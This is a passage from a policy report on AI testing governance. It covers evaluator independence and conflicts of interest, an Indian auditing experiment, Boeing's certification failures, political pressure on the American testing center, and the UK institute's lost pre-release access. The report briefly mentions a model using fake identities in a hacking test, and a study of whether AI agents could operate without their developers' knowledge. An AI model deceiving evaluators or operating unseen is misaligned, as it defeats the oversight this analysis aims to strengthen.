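Under this procedure, Amazon would have sent its report to the regulator in June, and the testing institute would have run the same prompts on other models. If Anthropic's account is correct, the institute would have found by Saturday evening that the other models could do the same, and Anthropic would have had 30 days to fix the flaw with Fable 5 still running. If not, the regulator would have had evidence for a stricter measure and could have published its reasons.

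### What deployers need to know

Anthropic's customers had no time to prepare for the shutdown. Earlier in June, the company had given more than 150 organisations access to Mythos, and many were using it to find flaws in their own systems. Bloomberg Government reports that after the shutdown, more than a hundred executives from technology and security companies asked the government to lift its ban, arguing that the ban had taken the best models away from defenders. Al Carns, a British member of Parliament, said that British hospitals had been piloting the model and no longer could.

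Customers would have had difficulties even if Anthropic had been able to block only foreigners. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig told developers and customers to consider whether they need controls based on their users' nationality. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, warned that such restrictions divide teams that rely on foreign engineers and may push people towards workarounds that nobody can monitor.

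Before deployers sign a contract, the developer should tell them who can suspend the model, on what grounds, and which model would replace it. A hospital, for example, could then test its software on the replacement before any suspension. Brian Hengesbaugh, a lawyer whom Bracy quotes, advises companies to include the loss of an AI model in their business continuity plans.

Once an investigation begins, telling every customer about an unrepaired flaw could help attackers exploit it before it is fixed. Deployers need to know what will change for them, such as a filter that from Thursday may refuse requests about network security, but they rarely need to know how the attack works. If the regulator is considering a suspension and nobody is yet exploiting the flaw, hospitals and other essential services should get at least 72 hours' warning so that they can switch to an alternative in an orderly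 way.

A suspension notice should state which models and customers it covers, who ordered the suspension and when the next update will come. Many hospitals and banks buy their models through a cloud platform and have no contract with the developer. Developers should therefore send the notice to cloud platforms at the same time as to their direct customers, and the platforms should have to pass it on within an hour.

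Deployers also need a notice when the model returns. A new filter made the Fable 5 that came back on 1 July behave differently from the one Anthropic had turned off. A bank that reconnected its software without testing it could have found that tasks which worked on 11 June now failed or went to a weaker model.

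## Independence from AI developers

Even a regulator with clear thresholds and deadlines has to rely on what evaluators report. If an evaluator softens a bad result to stay on good terms with a developer, the evidence can seem to support an unsafe release. Capture, in which an overseer comes to serve those it oversees, seldom requires bribery. Evaluators depend on developers for fees, access to models, future jobs, research partnerships and technical help, and any of these can make them reluctant to report bad results.

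### Fees and donations

Apollo Research generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a market rate. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) prohibits fees that depend on the results. Apollo accepts no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and staff with a financial interest in a company stay out of its evaluation. The ban on investments has mattered more since January 2026, when Apollo announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Despite these rules, Apollo may still have an incentive to favour organisations that could hire it again.

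METR relies mainly on donations. It takes no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers, though the companies give it free credits for running models. It also lists AISI among its funders, which creates a possible conflict of interest because AISI wants METR to review an accident in AISI's hacking tests.

Donors can have ties to developers too. Jaan Tallinn, Eric Schmidt and Dustin Moskovitz all invested in Anthropic's 2021 funding round. Tallinn is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Sciences, both of which support METR. Moskovitz is the main donor behind Open Philanthropy, which recommended a grant of almost $2.2 million to Apollo, according to its *Apollo Research general support*. An evaluator reporting on Anthropic should disclose such links, although they don't show that a donor influenced a finding.

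### Fear of losing access

An evaluator that takes no fees from AI developers can still lose access to their models. In early 2026 METR assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without their developers' knowledge. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements.

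METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that its need for good relations with AI companies influenced its work. A company could withdraw without the public finding out. It could also remove its own non-public information from the report, and METR rarely contested these removals. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

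METR stands by its conclusions, and because it disclosed these limits, readers can allow for them. The most worrying limit is that a company could withdraw without readers knowing. If a fifth company had joined, disliked its private report and left, readers would have seen four participants and no sign of a problem. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* also explains that METR never meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight, though a customer who reads that METR tested a model could easily assume both.

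The AI Security Institute argues that outside evaluators have legitimacy because they are free of conflicts of interest, and that they improve safety by acting as "a constructive partner to frontier AI developers". Independence and partnership are both reasonable aims, but a partner that hopes to receive a developer's next model has a reason to soften its criticism.

### Staff who change sides

AISI recruits people who know how developers work, many of whom used to work for one. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, previously led OpenAI's governance team. She became the institute's vice-chair in September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The chief scientist and the research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, according to AISI. The Star reports that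 staff below the senior leaders earn up to £145,000 a year and that many turned down multimillion-dollar packages from AI companies. Turning down those packages suggests good motives, but the companies may still want to hire these staff later.

People have moved both ways between AI developers and CAISI's predecessor, the U.S. AI Safety Institute. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* named Paul Christiano as head of AI safety. He had led a research team at OpenAI and founded the organisation that METR grew out of. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, who had overseen its testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, had left. She now runs a department at Anthropic, according to Concordia's *Elizabeth Kelly*. There is no evidence that she favoured the company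 while in office. American law restricts how former officials may lobby their old agencies but generally lets them join a company they dealt with.

The strictest conflict-of-interest rules Britain has published for AISI apply to its chair, Ian Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025) records that he sold his shares in Anthropic and two other AI companies in the institute's field. He received their price as of June 2023, when he took the post, so he could not profit from any later rise in their value. Anthropic was valued at about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and almost $900 billion by mid-2026. Hogarth still works for an investment firm but takes no part in its decisions about companies within AISI's scope.

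Recusal, or staying out of decisions that involve a conflict of interest, works less well when the conflict covers much of the job. In September 2026 Matt Clifford joined Anthropic to run its international affairs while chairing ARIA, a British public agency that funds research. A government department had already approved safeguards, but the chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the AI minister in a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), whether any conflict was too serious for recusal to manage. Clifford announced his resignation from ARIA five days after joining Anthropic (Stan, *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*, 2026). The same arrangement would have been even harder to defend at a testing institute, since ARIA does not test models for release.

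Cooling-off periods limit what people can do after leaving public office. When Rishi Sunak, the former UK prime minister, became an adviser to Anthropic, the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), which vetted such jobs, barred him for two years from lobbying the government or advising on bids for its contracts. But ACOBA's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* (2025) counts the two years from his last day in office, in July 2024, so the limits covered less than a year of his new job.

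### Shared research and borrowed information

Evaluators also help shape developers' safety policies. Apollo once advised a developer on the part of its policy that deals with deceptive models, according to an audio version of a post by Apollo Research. METR developed an early version of the approach behind many companies' policies. This work can improve the policies, but an evaluator may be slow to notice a weakness in rules it helped write. The four conflict-of-interest rules Apollo published in 2025 do not address this problem.

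AISI runs the Alignment Project, a fund for outside research whose listed backers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* puts OpenAI's contribution at £5.6 million, about a fifth of the £27 million fund. The money supports research rather than AISI's tests, and OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that a separate charity helps administer the grant. Even so, a critical AISI report on an OpenAI model could make the company less likely to contribute again.

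It is harder for evaluators to avoid relying on the developer's information. The Star reports that companies do not tell AISI's researchers how they train their leading models. The developer may also be able to see the researchers' test questions, and *Position* (2025) argues that evaluators without enough privacy are hard to trust as independent.

Developers' employees could fill some of the gaps, but they take a risk if they talk to outsiders. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for allegedly giving confidential information to an outside safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). OpenAI called it a "breach of trust", while the researchers accused the company of putting its corporate interests before safety (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).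 Companies need to be able to protect their secrets, but a law could still protect public safety by protecting employees who take their concerns to the regulator, which can keep the information confidential.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to make auditors more honest comes from factories in India. Starting in 1996, the state of Gujarat required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measured their pollution three times a year and reported to the state regulator. The rules barred an audit firm from working for the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports. But plants often paid less for an audit than the measurements alone would have cost, which suggests that some auditors invented the results.

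Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system on 473 plants over two years. About half of the plants, chosen at random, kept the usual arrangements. The other half got a package of four changes:

- **Random assignment:** the researchers chose each plant's auditor.
- **Central payment:** auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, about $900, from a common pool. Other plants reported paying 24,000 rupees on average.
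- **Repeat checks:** engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Pay for accuracy:** in the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for suspended particles in the air, but repeat checks put the true figure at 59%. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit, and many of these false readings were just below it. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from picking better firms.

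About six months after the last audit, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower among plants in the reformed group than in the other group. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The dirtiest plants faced the greatest risk of severe penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was just above the limit.

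Because the researchers introduced the changes together, they could not measure how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomize it separately. They estimated the cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300, but warned that these figures were far from definitive. They also measured results for only two years, and the checkers might eventually have started colluding with the auditors.

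### From hundreds of factories to a few developers

Gujarat's regulator could draw on dozens of audit firms. An AI regulator might have four suitable evaluators for six leading developers, and perhaps only one that can test for biological weapons risks. Random assignment would often send the same people back to the same company. It would still stop the developer from dismissing an evaluator over a bad report, but both sides would know they were likely to work together again.

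Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to learn about a client. That would suit AI because evaluators have to learn how a developer's safeguards, computers and records work. A two- or three-year assignment covering all of a developer's releases would save evaluators from starting again with every model. The researchers also note that reputation may matter more in a market with few firms, because each has more to lose from a scandal, but they cite recent American history as evidence that reputation alone does not keep reports reliable.

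Repeat checks would need more changes to work for AI. A second engineer can measure the same chimney, but a second evaluator needs access to the exact version of the model that the first one tested. AI results also vary by chance, so a different score does not prove that anyone lied. The larger problem is that an evaluator that favors the developer can mislead without falsifying anything. It can skip an awkward test, give the model too few tokens to show what it can do, or describe a serious flaw in mild language. In some repeat checks, the second team should therefore start from the original question and choose its own methods before it sees the first team's answer.

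The Gujarat case also shows that honest reports change companies' behaviour mainly when the companies expect consequences. An AI regulator that never delays a release could pay for excellent audits and still see little improvement in the models.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

American aircraft certification shows how an overseer can come to depend on a company's own staff. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing. Boeing surveyed the employees who did this certification work that year, and 39% of respondents perceived undue pressure, while 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

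During development, Boeing gave flight-control software called MCAS more power to push the aircraft's nose down. The FAA officials who set the pilot training requirements did not learn about an important part of this change in time, and they agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. After the two crashes, Boeing admitted in a settlement with prosecutors that two of its pilots had deceived those officials. A jury later acquitted the only pilot to stand trial.

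Boeing's delegates were Boeing employees, so their closest equivalent in AI is the developer's own safety team. Outside evaluators such as METR and AISI are more independent than the delegates were. In other respects the FAA was in a stronger position than these evaluators, because it had detailed safety standards, spent about five years on the certification and could refuse to approve the aircraft. An AI evaluator may have a few weeks, no agreed standard and no power over the release. Both the FAA and AI evaluators depend on the company to tell them about late changes.

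In 2019 the FAA's acting head estimated that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to end delegation and do all the work itself. Congress kept delegation in 2020, but required the FAA to approve each new member of a manufacturer's certification unit and introduced penalties for supervisors who interfere with the unit's work. An AI law could likewise let developers' employees run many of the tests while protecting those employees from pressure. It could also have outsiders repeat the most important tests.

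### What honesty costs an auditor

The choice of auditor matters because an auditor whom the developer pays and can dismiss may gain financially from lying. Suppose a developer pays an auditor $2 million a year, and the auditor expects the work to last another three years. If an unfavorable report brings a 50% chance of dismissal, honesty costs the auditor an expected $3 million, half of the $6 million in remaining fees. A false report risks a $10 million penalty, so the expected penalty is $1 million if the chance of getting caught is 10% and $4 million if it is 40%. The auditor does better financially by lying whenever that chance is below 30%.

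| Who chooses the auditor | Chance of catching a false report | Expected cost of honesty | Expected cost of lying | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | 10% | $3 million | $1 million | Lying |
| The developer | 40% | $3 million | $4 million | Honesty |
| The regulator | 10% | None | $1 million | Honesty |
| The regulator | 40% | None | $4 million | Honesty |

When a central body assigns auditors, they can report honestly without the risk that the developer will dismiss them. Repeat checks make it riskier for an auditor to lie. The September 2026 accord requires American companies to hire auditors but lets each company pick its own, so these auditors are in the position shown in the top two rows of the table.

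Repeat checks are still needed when auditors are assigned, because the developer could offer the auditor something else, such as a consulting contract. If the chance of detection is 10%, the auditor would profit from lying in return for any offer worth more than $1 million. At 40%, the offer would have to be worth more than $4 million. Either sum is small for a leading developer, so the regulator should also ban auditors from doing other work for the companies they audit, during the assignment and for some time afterwards.

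Deterrence also depends on how the regulator spreads its checks. If it rechecks one audit in five and catches every false report among them, the expected penalty is $2 million, which is too little to deter an auditor whom the developer can dismiss. If it instead repeats a random fifth of the tests in every audit, it has about a 67% chance of rechecking at least one of five tests that an auditor falsified.

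The calculation leaves out professional pride, which keeps many auditors honest. It also treats the whole fee as profit, although an auditor that lost a client would save some costs and might find other work. A small evaluator with $2 million in assets cannot pay a $10 million fine, so even at a 40% chance of detection, its expected loss would be only $800,000. For such firms, the regulator would need to rely on suspending their licences or requiring insurance.

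### What the remedies cost

A regulator that assigns evaluators at random may send a cybersecurity specialist to test for biological risks. To avoid this, it could draw separately within each field. Where only one evaluator is competent, the regulator could appoint it openly and check more of its work. The developer should be able to object to an evaluator for a stated reason, such as a contract with a rival, but the regulator should decide. Evaluators' pay should come from a common pool, which a levy could fund.

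Assigning auditors to developers may also reduce cooperation, because engineers talk more freely to people they trust, and a developer may treat an auditor it did not choose as an opponent. Longer assignments would give auditors and developers time to build a working relationship. Developers could still invite METR or Apollo for extra studies, as long as these did not replace the required evaluation.

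A government institute should keep doing joint research with developers because it learns a great deal from the work. But staff who work on a joint project should not have the final say over a report on that developer's models. Grants from developers should go through an independent charity that chooses the projects and commits the money for several years, so that no company can cut off funds after an unfavorable report.

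Strict employment rules could deter an institute's best recruits. Many specialists would refuse to join if they were banned from working for any developer for two years after leaving, because the ban would rule out most of the employers that need a tester's skills. A better rule would limit which decisions staff take part in. New staff would sell their shares in developers and spend a year away from evaluations of their former employer, though they could explain its systems to colleagues. Anyone negotiating for a job with a developer would have to declare it and stop work on that company's models at once.

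Former testers could join a developer after six months' leave on full pay, but could not represent it before the institute for two years. The two years would start when they joined the developer, which would avoid the weakness in Sunak's terms. If 15 people a year left AISI for developers and each earned £145,000, the leave would cost about £1.1 million, or less than 2% of the institute's basic budget. The director and others who approve reports should wait a year before joining a developer, because they have the most influence over what the institute publishes.

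## Independence from the government of the day

Random assignment and cooling-off periods protect a testing body from the influence of developers, but not of ministers. A government may want to help its AI companies, avoid a scandal before an election or hide a model's abilities from other countries. It usually appoints the testing body's head, funds its work and controls what it publishes. The US testing center, CAISI, changed a great deal during 2026 without a new law.

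### The American center in 2026

In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the center, then called CAISI. Within days the department replaced him with Chris Fall, a science official from President Trump's first term. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that a department spokesman confirmed Fall's selection on the record.

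Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report that Burns started on a Monday and that the White House forced him out that Thursday. Unnamed sources told the Post that he was forced out because officials objected to his time at Anthropic, which had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models. In Mitchell's slightly different account, Burns was still going through the hiring formalities when the department picked Fall.

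In May the department removed its announcement of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, less than a week after posting it. Reuters checked the site and reported the removal in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026).

The pause in public reports is harder to document. In June the Wall Street Journal cited unnamed sources who said that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the center to stop publishing its model reviews while the government implemented the new executive order. *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, Gizmodo's summary of the article, includes a White House spokeswoman's comment that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. In it she neither confirmed nor denied the instruction.

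Fall resigned in July after three months, and Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head. The Commerce Department confirmed both to Axios. An unnamed official added that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary, though the department's statement in April had called him the next director and mentioned no time limit. The department expected to name a successor within weeks, but the post was still vacant in November.

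On 30 June Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, urged the White House to let the center publish its research where possible (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). On 13 August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked the Commerce Secretary to justify both directors' departures, the deleted page and the blocked reports. Khanna (2026) relied on press coverage of these events, so his letter does not independently confirm them.

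The center kept publishing some work, although the Associated Press reported in November, in a story that ABC News carried, that it had stopped making its research public. CAISI (2026) released an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on 17 July and a joint report with AISI on another Chinese model, Kimi K3, six days later. It has also kept issuing guidance. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited public comments on a draft about measuring how much a model helps people with a task. But NIST's list of the center's work includes no assessment of an American model since June. If a center publishes only the faults of foreign models, the public will get a lopsided picture even if every report is accurate.

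On 29 September President Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026), and the center changed its name to match. Days later he put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI (Duster, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*, 2026).

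On 12 October, the news website The Information reported a plan to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) repeats a senior Commerce official's claim that the Commerce Secretary had invited the two men to help manage the center six months earlier. If that is true, the White House was involved in running the center before the pause in June. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

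These accounts are more credible because they come from different newsrooms and are consistent with each other. But they all rely on unnamed officials, and an informal reporting line may leave no document that could confirm or refute them.

### Closer to the White House

The Associated Press reported that some critics feared the White House might alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that working closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

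The supporters have a point about influence. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the center was only peripherally involved when the government restricted Mythos and Fable in June, and when it delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. A White House official told The Information that the center's leaders were moved because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department. If the center had been more involved in those decisions in June, someone might have tried Amazon's trick on other models before the letter went out.

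The center can gain that influence, though, by getting its findings to the White House quickly, without letting the White House control who else reads them. An informal arrangement also does not guarantee lasting influence, since the next adviser can ignore the center.

### Secrecy and publication

According to Gizmodo, the officials who wanted to pause the reports feared that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. This concern is serious because a full test report might include the instructions that got past a model's filters or the order of steps in a successful attack. Even a simple ranking shows criminals which model is most worth stealing access to.

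Some critics of the government's secrecy accept part of this argument. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, agrees that classifying the hacking benchmark keeps adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. According to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, thought there could be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but none to hide how the government's testing programme works.

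Secrecy is most useful before a flaw is fixed or a model is released. Once the model is on sale, a skilled attacker can test it privately, but a hospital without testers depends on published results. Hickok also objects that the order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Without these checks, secrecy protects officials from criticism as well as protecting the public from attackers.

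An institute can publish much of a result without giving instructions for an attack. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in the 32-step simulated attack that AISI also used on Mythos, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps. The report explains that the simulation had no active defenders and that the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, but it does not describe how to carry out the attack. It also averages the American results and doesn't name the models in the text. Defenders can learn roughly what they face from these results, but the results don't help a bank choose between two American models.

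Security agencies already have a system for sharing documents with limited audiences, the Traffic Light Protocol. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) carries the label "TLP:CLEAR", which lets recipients share it with anyone. GREEN limits a document to a professional community, AMBER to the recipient's organisation and those of its clients who need it, and RED to particular people. A testing body could divide each report in the same way:

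| Part of the result | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, test dates and terms of access | Everyone | On the day of release |
| Whether the model crossed each danger threshold | Everyone | On the day of release |
| Scores, with their uncertainty and the token budget | Everyone | Within 30 days, or after repair if they point to an open flaw |
| Types of system at risk | Software makers and essential services that need to act | As soon as the testers confirm the danger |
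| Working attacks, successful prompts and test questions | The developer, the regulator and legislators with security clearance | At once; the public gets only what is safe after repair |

An official who wants to withhold more than this should have to sign a certificate citing one of a few legal grounds, such as an unrepaired flaw or information about weapons. Embarrassment to the government or a developer should not be a valid ground. The certificate could lapse after 90 days unless the official renewed it with fresh reasons. The testing body should publish the number of certificates in force, so that the public can at least see how much officials are withholding.

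### What ministers can change on their own

No statute defines the American center's work, so in 2025 the Commerce Secretary needed only a press release to announce its new name and purpose (*Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*).

AISI has a similar weakness. It publishes results on named American models, such as Mythos Preview, and in July 2026 it published hacking results for two Chinese ones. No law requires it to publish. A technology secretary could replace its chair, move its money to another programme, narrow its subject matter, as Peter Kyle did in 2025, or tell it to stop publishing. The Civil Service Code offers some protection by requiring officials to be honest and objective. A minister could not properly order AISI's staff to change a score, but could order them not to publish it.

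The EU AI Office is harder to redirect, because the AI Act gives its main powers to the Commission and only the European Parliament and the member states' governments can amend the Act. But the Commission set up the office through a decision in January 2024, which it could revise. The office is part of a department that also funds AI research and promotes the use of AI in European industry. Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, therefore oversees both the growth of the industry and the investigation of its leading companies.

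Without any new law, the Commission could move staff from enforcement to industrial policy or decline to open a case. The AI Act provides for a panel of independent scientists that can formally alert the AI Office to a systemic risk. An alert makes it harder for the Commission to claim it did not know about the risk, but does not oblige it to act.

### Protections written into law

Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) shows how Parliament can protect a body whose findings may embarrass the government. Chancellors, who run the Treasury, used to make the official economic forecasts and had a reason to be optimistic. A 2011 act gave the job to the OBR and let it decide how to do it.

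The act also bars the OBR from examining alternatives to the government's policies. This restriction helps protect its independence, because the OBR judges the effects of a budget without offering a rival one. A testing body could likewise report what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, and leave others to recommend whether to release it.

The OBR's chair serves a five-year term, and the Chancellor needs the consent of the House of Commons Treasury Committee to appoint or dismiss the chair. Under the same rule, an AI minister who disliked a test result would have to persuade a committee, probably in public, before removing the head of the institute.

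The UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) must publish at least two forecasts a year and send its reports to Parliament. It also has a legal right to the government information it needs. These rules did not stop the Chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, from announcing about £45 billion of tax cuts in September 2022 without asking for a forecast, although the OBR had offered one. The pound and government bonds fell sharply. In 2024 Parliament passed a law that requires the OBR to assess very large tax and spending measures even if the government has not asked it to.

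A testing body needs the same freedom to begin tests, because a minister who decides which models it tests can avoid a bad report without suppressing one. A vague duty to publish is also easy to avoid. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed the American center to publish evaluations of Chinese models' censorship and propaganda "as appropriate". Khanna cites reports that the center has stopped publishing these evaluations, which the phrase "as appropriate" would allow.

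The NTSB, the American accident investigator, has a stronger right to speak directly to legislators. When it sends the president a budget request or a comment on a bill, it must send Congress a copy at the same time. The law forbids other officials from requiring the board to submit them for approval first. If the same rule covered test reports, the White House could read the center's findings early but could not edit them before Congress saw them.

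Funding is the weakest part of the OBR model because the OBR's budget comes through the Treasury. Publishing a multi-year budget makes cuts visible but does not prevent them. Britain's National Audit Office, which audits government spending, is better protected because a commission of members of Parliament examines its budget request. In the United States, Congress could set aside a fixed sum for the center and forbid the Commerce Department from spending it on anything else.

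### Removing officials in the United States

American law makes it difficult to protect the head of a testing body. The Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that Congress cannot take part in removing officials who carry out the law, except through impeachment, so Congress could not copy the British committee's veto. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the court struck down a rule that let the president dismiss the single head of a powerful agency only for cause, such as neglect of duty.

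*Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 Supreme Court decision, allowed Congress to bar the president from removing members of some commissions without cause. In 2025 the court let President Trump remove members of several commissions while their lawsuits continued. It also agreed to hear *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about whether to overrule the 1935 decision.

Legal limits on removing an agency's members may now offer little protection. NTSB members serve five-year terms, and the law allows the president to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. President Trump nevertheless dismissed one of them, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, and Brown went to court. Members of the National Science Foundation's board also had fixed terms, but the White House removed all of them in April 2026, according to Times Higher Education's *National Science Foundation's future in doubt after board cull*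 (2026).

*Seila Law* still allows Congress to protect some lower-ranking officials from dismissal if they have limited duties and do not make policy. A director who only tests models and reports the results might fit that description, but a regulator who can stop a release almost certainly would not. This is another reason to keep the two jobs separate. Still, Congress should write a law that works even if the president can dismiss the director at will.

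Such a law would protect the reports more than the person who signs them. The center would have to publish a summary by a fixed date unless an official signed a withholding certificate, and send the full report to the relevant committees of Congress at the same time as the White House. If the director left, the most senior career scientist would take over until the government appointed a successor. A president who could not suppress a report might still appoint a director who runs weak tests, so the Government Accountability Office could hire outside testers to repeat a sample of the tests.

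Congress could also require the president to explain a dismissal in advance, but that rule is easy to break. The law already required the president to give 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general, an official who investigates waste and misconduct inside an agency. President Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them in January 2025 without giving that notice. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors.

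Elected politicians should still decide which dangers matter most, how much to spend on testing and how much risk the public should bear, and should be able to ask for an urgent test. A testing body also has to answer for its own mistakes, as the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility did in November 2025, when it accidentally made its forecast available online before the Chancellor's budget speech. Its chair, Richard Hughes, resigned within a week.

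## Testing models developed in another country

A few American and Chinese companies train the frontier models, so most governments have no leading AI developer within their borders. Yet hospitals, banks and public agencies around the world use these models, and criminals can use them against targets in any country. The Canadian or Kenyan legislature could give its testing body money, independence and clear duties and still be unable to make a foreign company send it a model. Even Britain's institute, the best-funded government institute in the field, lost access in the autumn of 2026.

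### The dispute over AISI's access

On 1 September Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). About a week later the Financial Times reported that AISI had not been able to test Mythos 5.1 before its launch, although similar American organisations had. Jones (2026) writes in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute. Anthropic said that only a set of American organisations could use the model for now, and that it was working with the US government to add partners in the US and abroad. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI "continues to collaborate closely" with the industry, including Anthropic.

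Anthropic did not explain why it had withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) noted that AISI had earlier caught Mythos 5 using fake identities in a hacking test, but found no sign that Anthropic had linked that incident to its decision.

A more likely explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model".

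Nobody has said publicly when the White House first made the request. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) describes it as an order that led Anthropic to hold back Mythos 5.1, whereas Politico said only that Anthropic appeared to have agreed. AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which came out two days after Mythos 5.1. So either the request came after Astra's tests, or it did not at first apply to both companies in the same way.

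Narayan, Britain's AI minister, lobbied privately. On 11 October, 17 days after Politico's report, the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its position. By then Mythos 5.1 had been in use for 40 days. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), developers could now share models with AISI without getting into trouble with the administration. The reversal did not require them to do so.

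In September, The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* argued that one withheld model might be an exception, and that Anthropic's next launch would show whether it was. The next launch was Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Kelly reported that AISI did not get early access to that model either. After the reversal, AISI tested Mythos 5.2 before its release. Anthropic's cooperation seems to have followed the White House's position, so a better relationship with the company would not have been enough to protect AISI's access.

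### Was the American reason a good one?

A model like Mythos can find unknown flaws in software that American agencies depend on, and whoever tests the model may learn of those flaws first. Wanting time to repair them is reasonable, but the same software also runs in British hospitals, and the request had no published time limit.

The US framework allows up to 30 days of government review before a developer gives a model to its first partners. If AISI had to wait for that review to end and then took the 20 business days that the EU code recommends, either it would finish about four weeks after the partners received the model or the release would have to be delayed by four weeks. The two institutes could avoid both outcomes by testing in parallel. If the US institute started five days earlier, AISI would still have 25 days, and it could agree to report any flaw it found in American systems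 to US agencies the same day.

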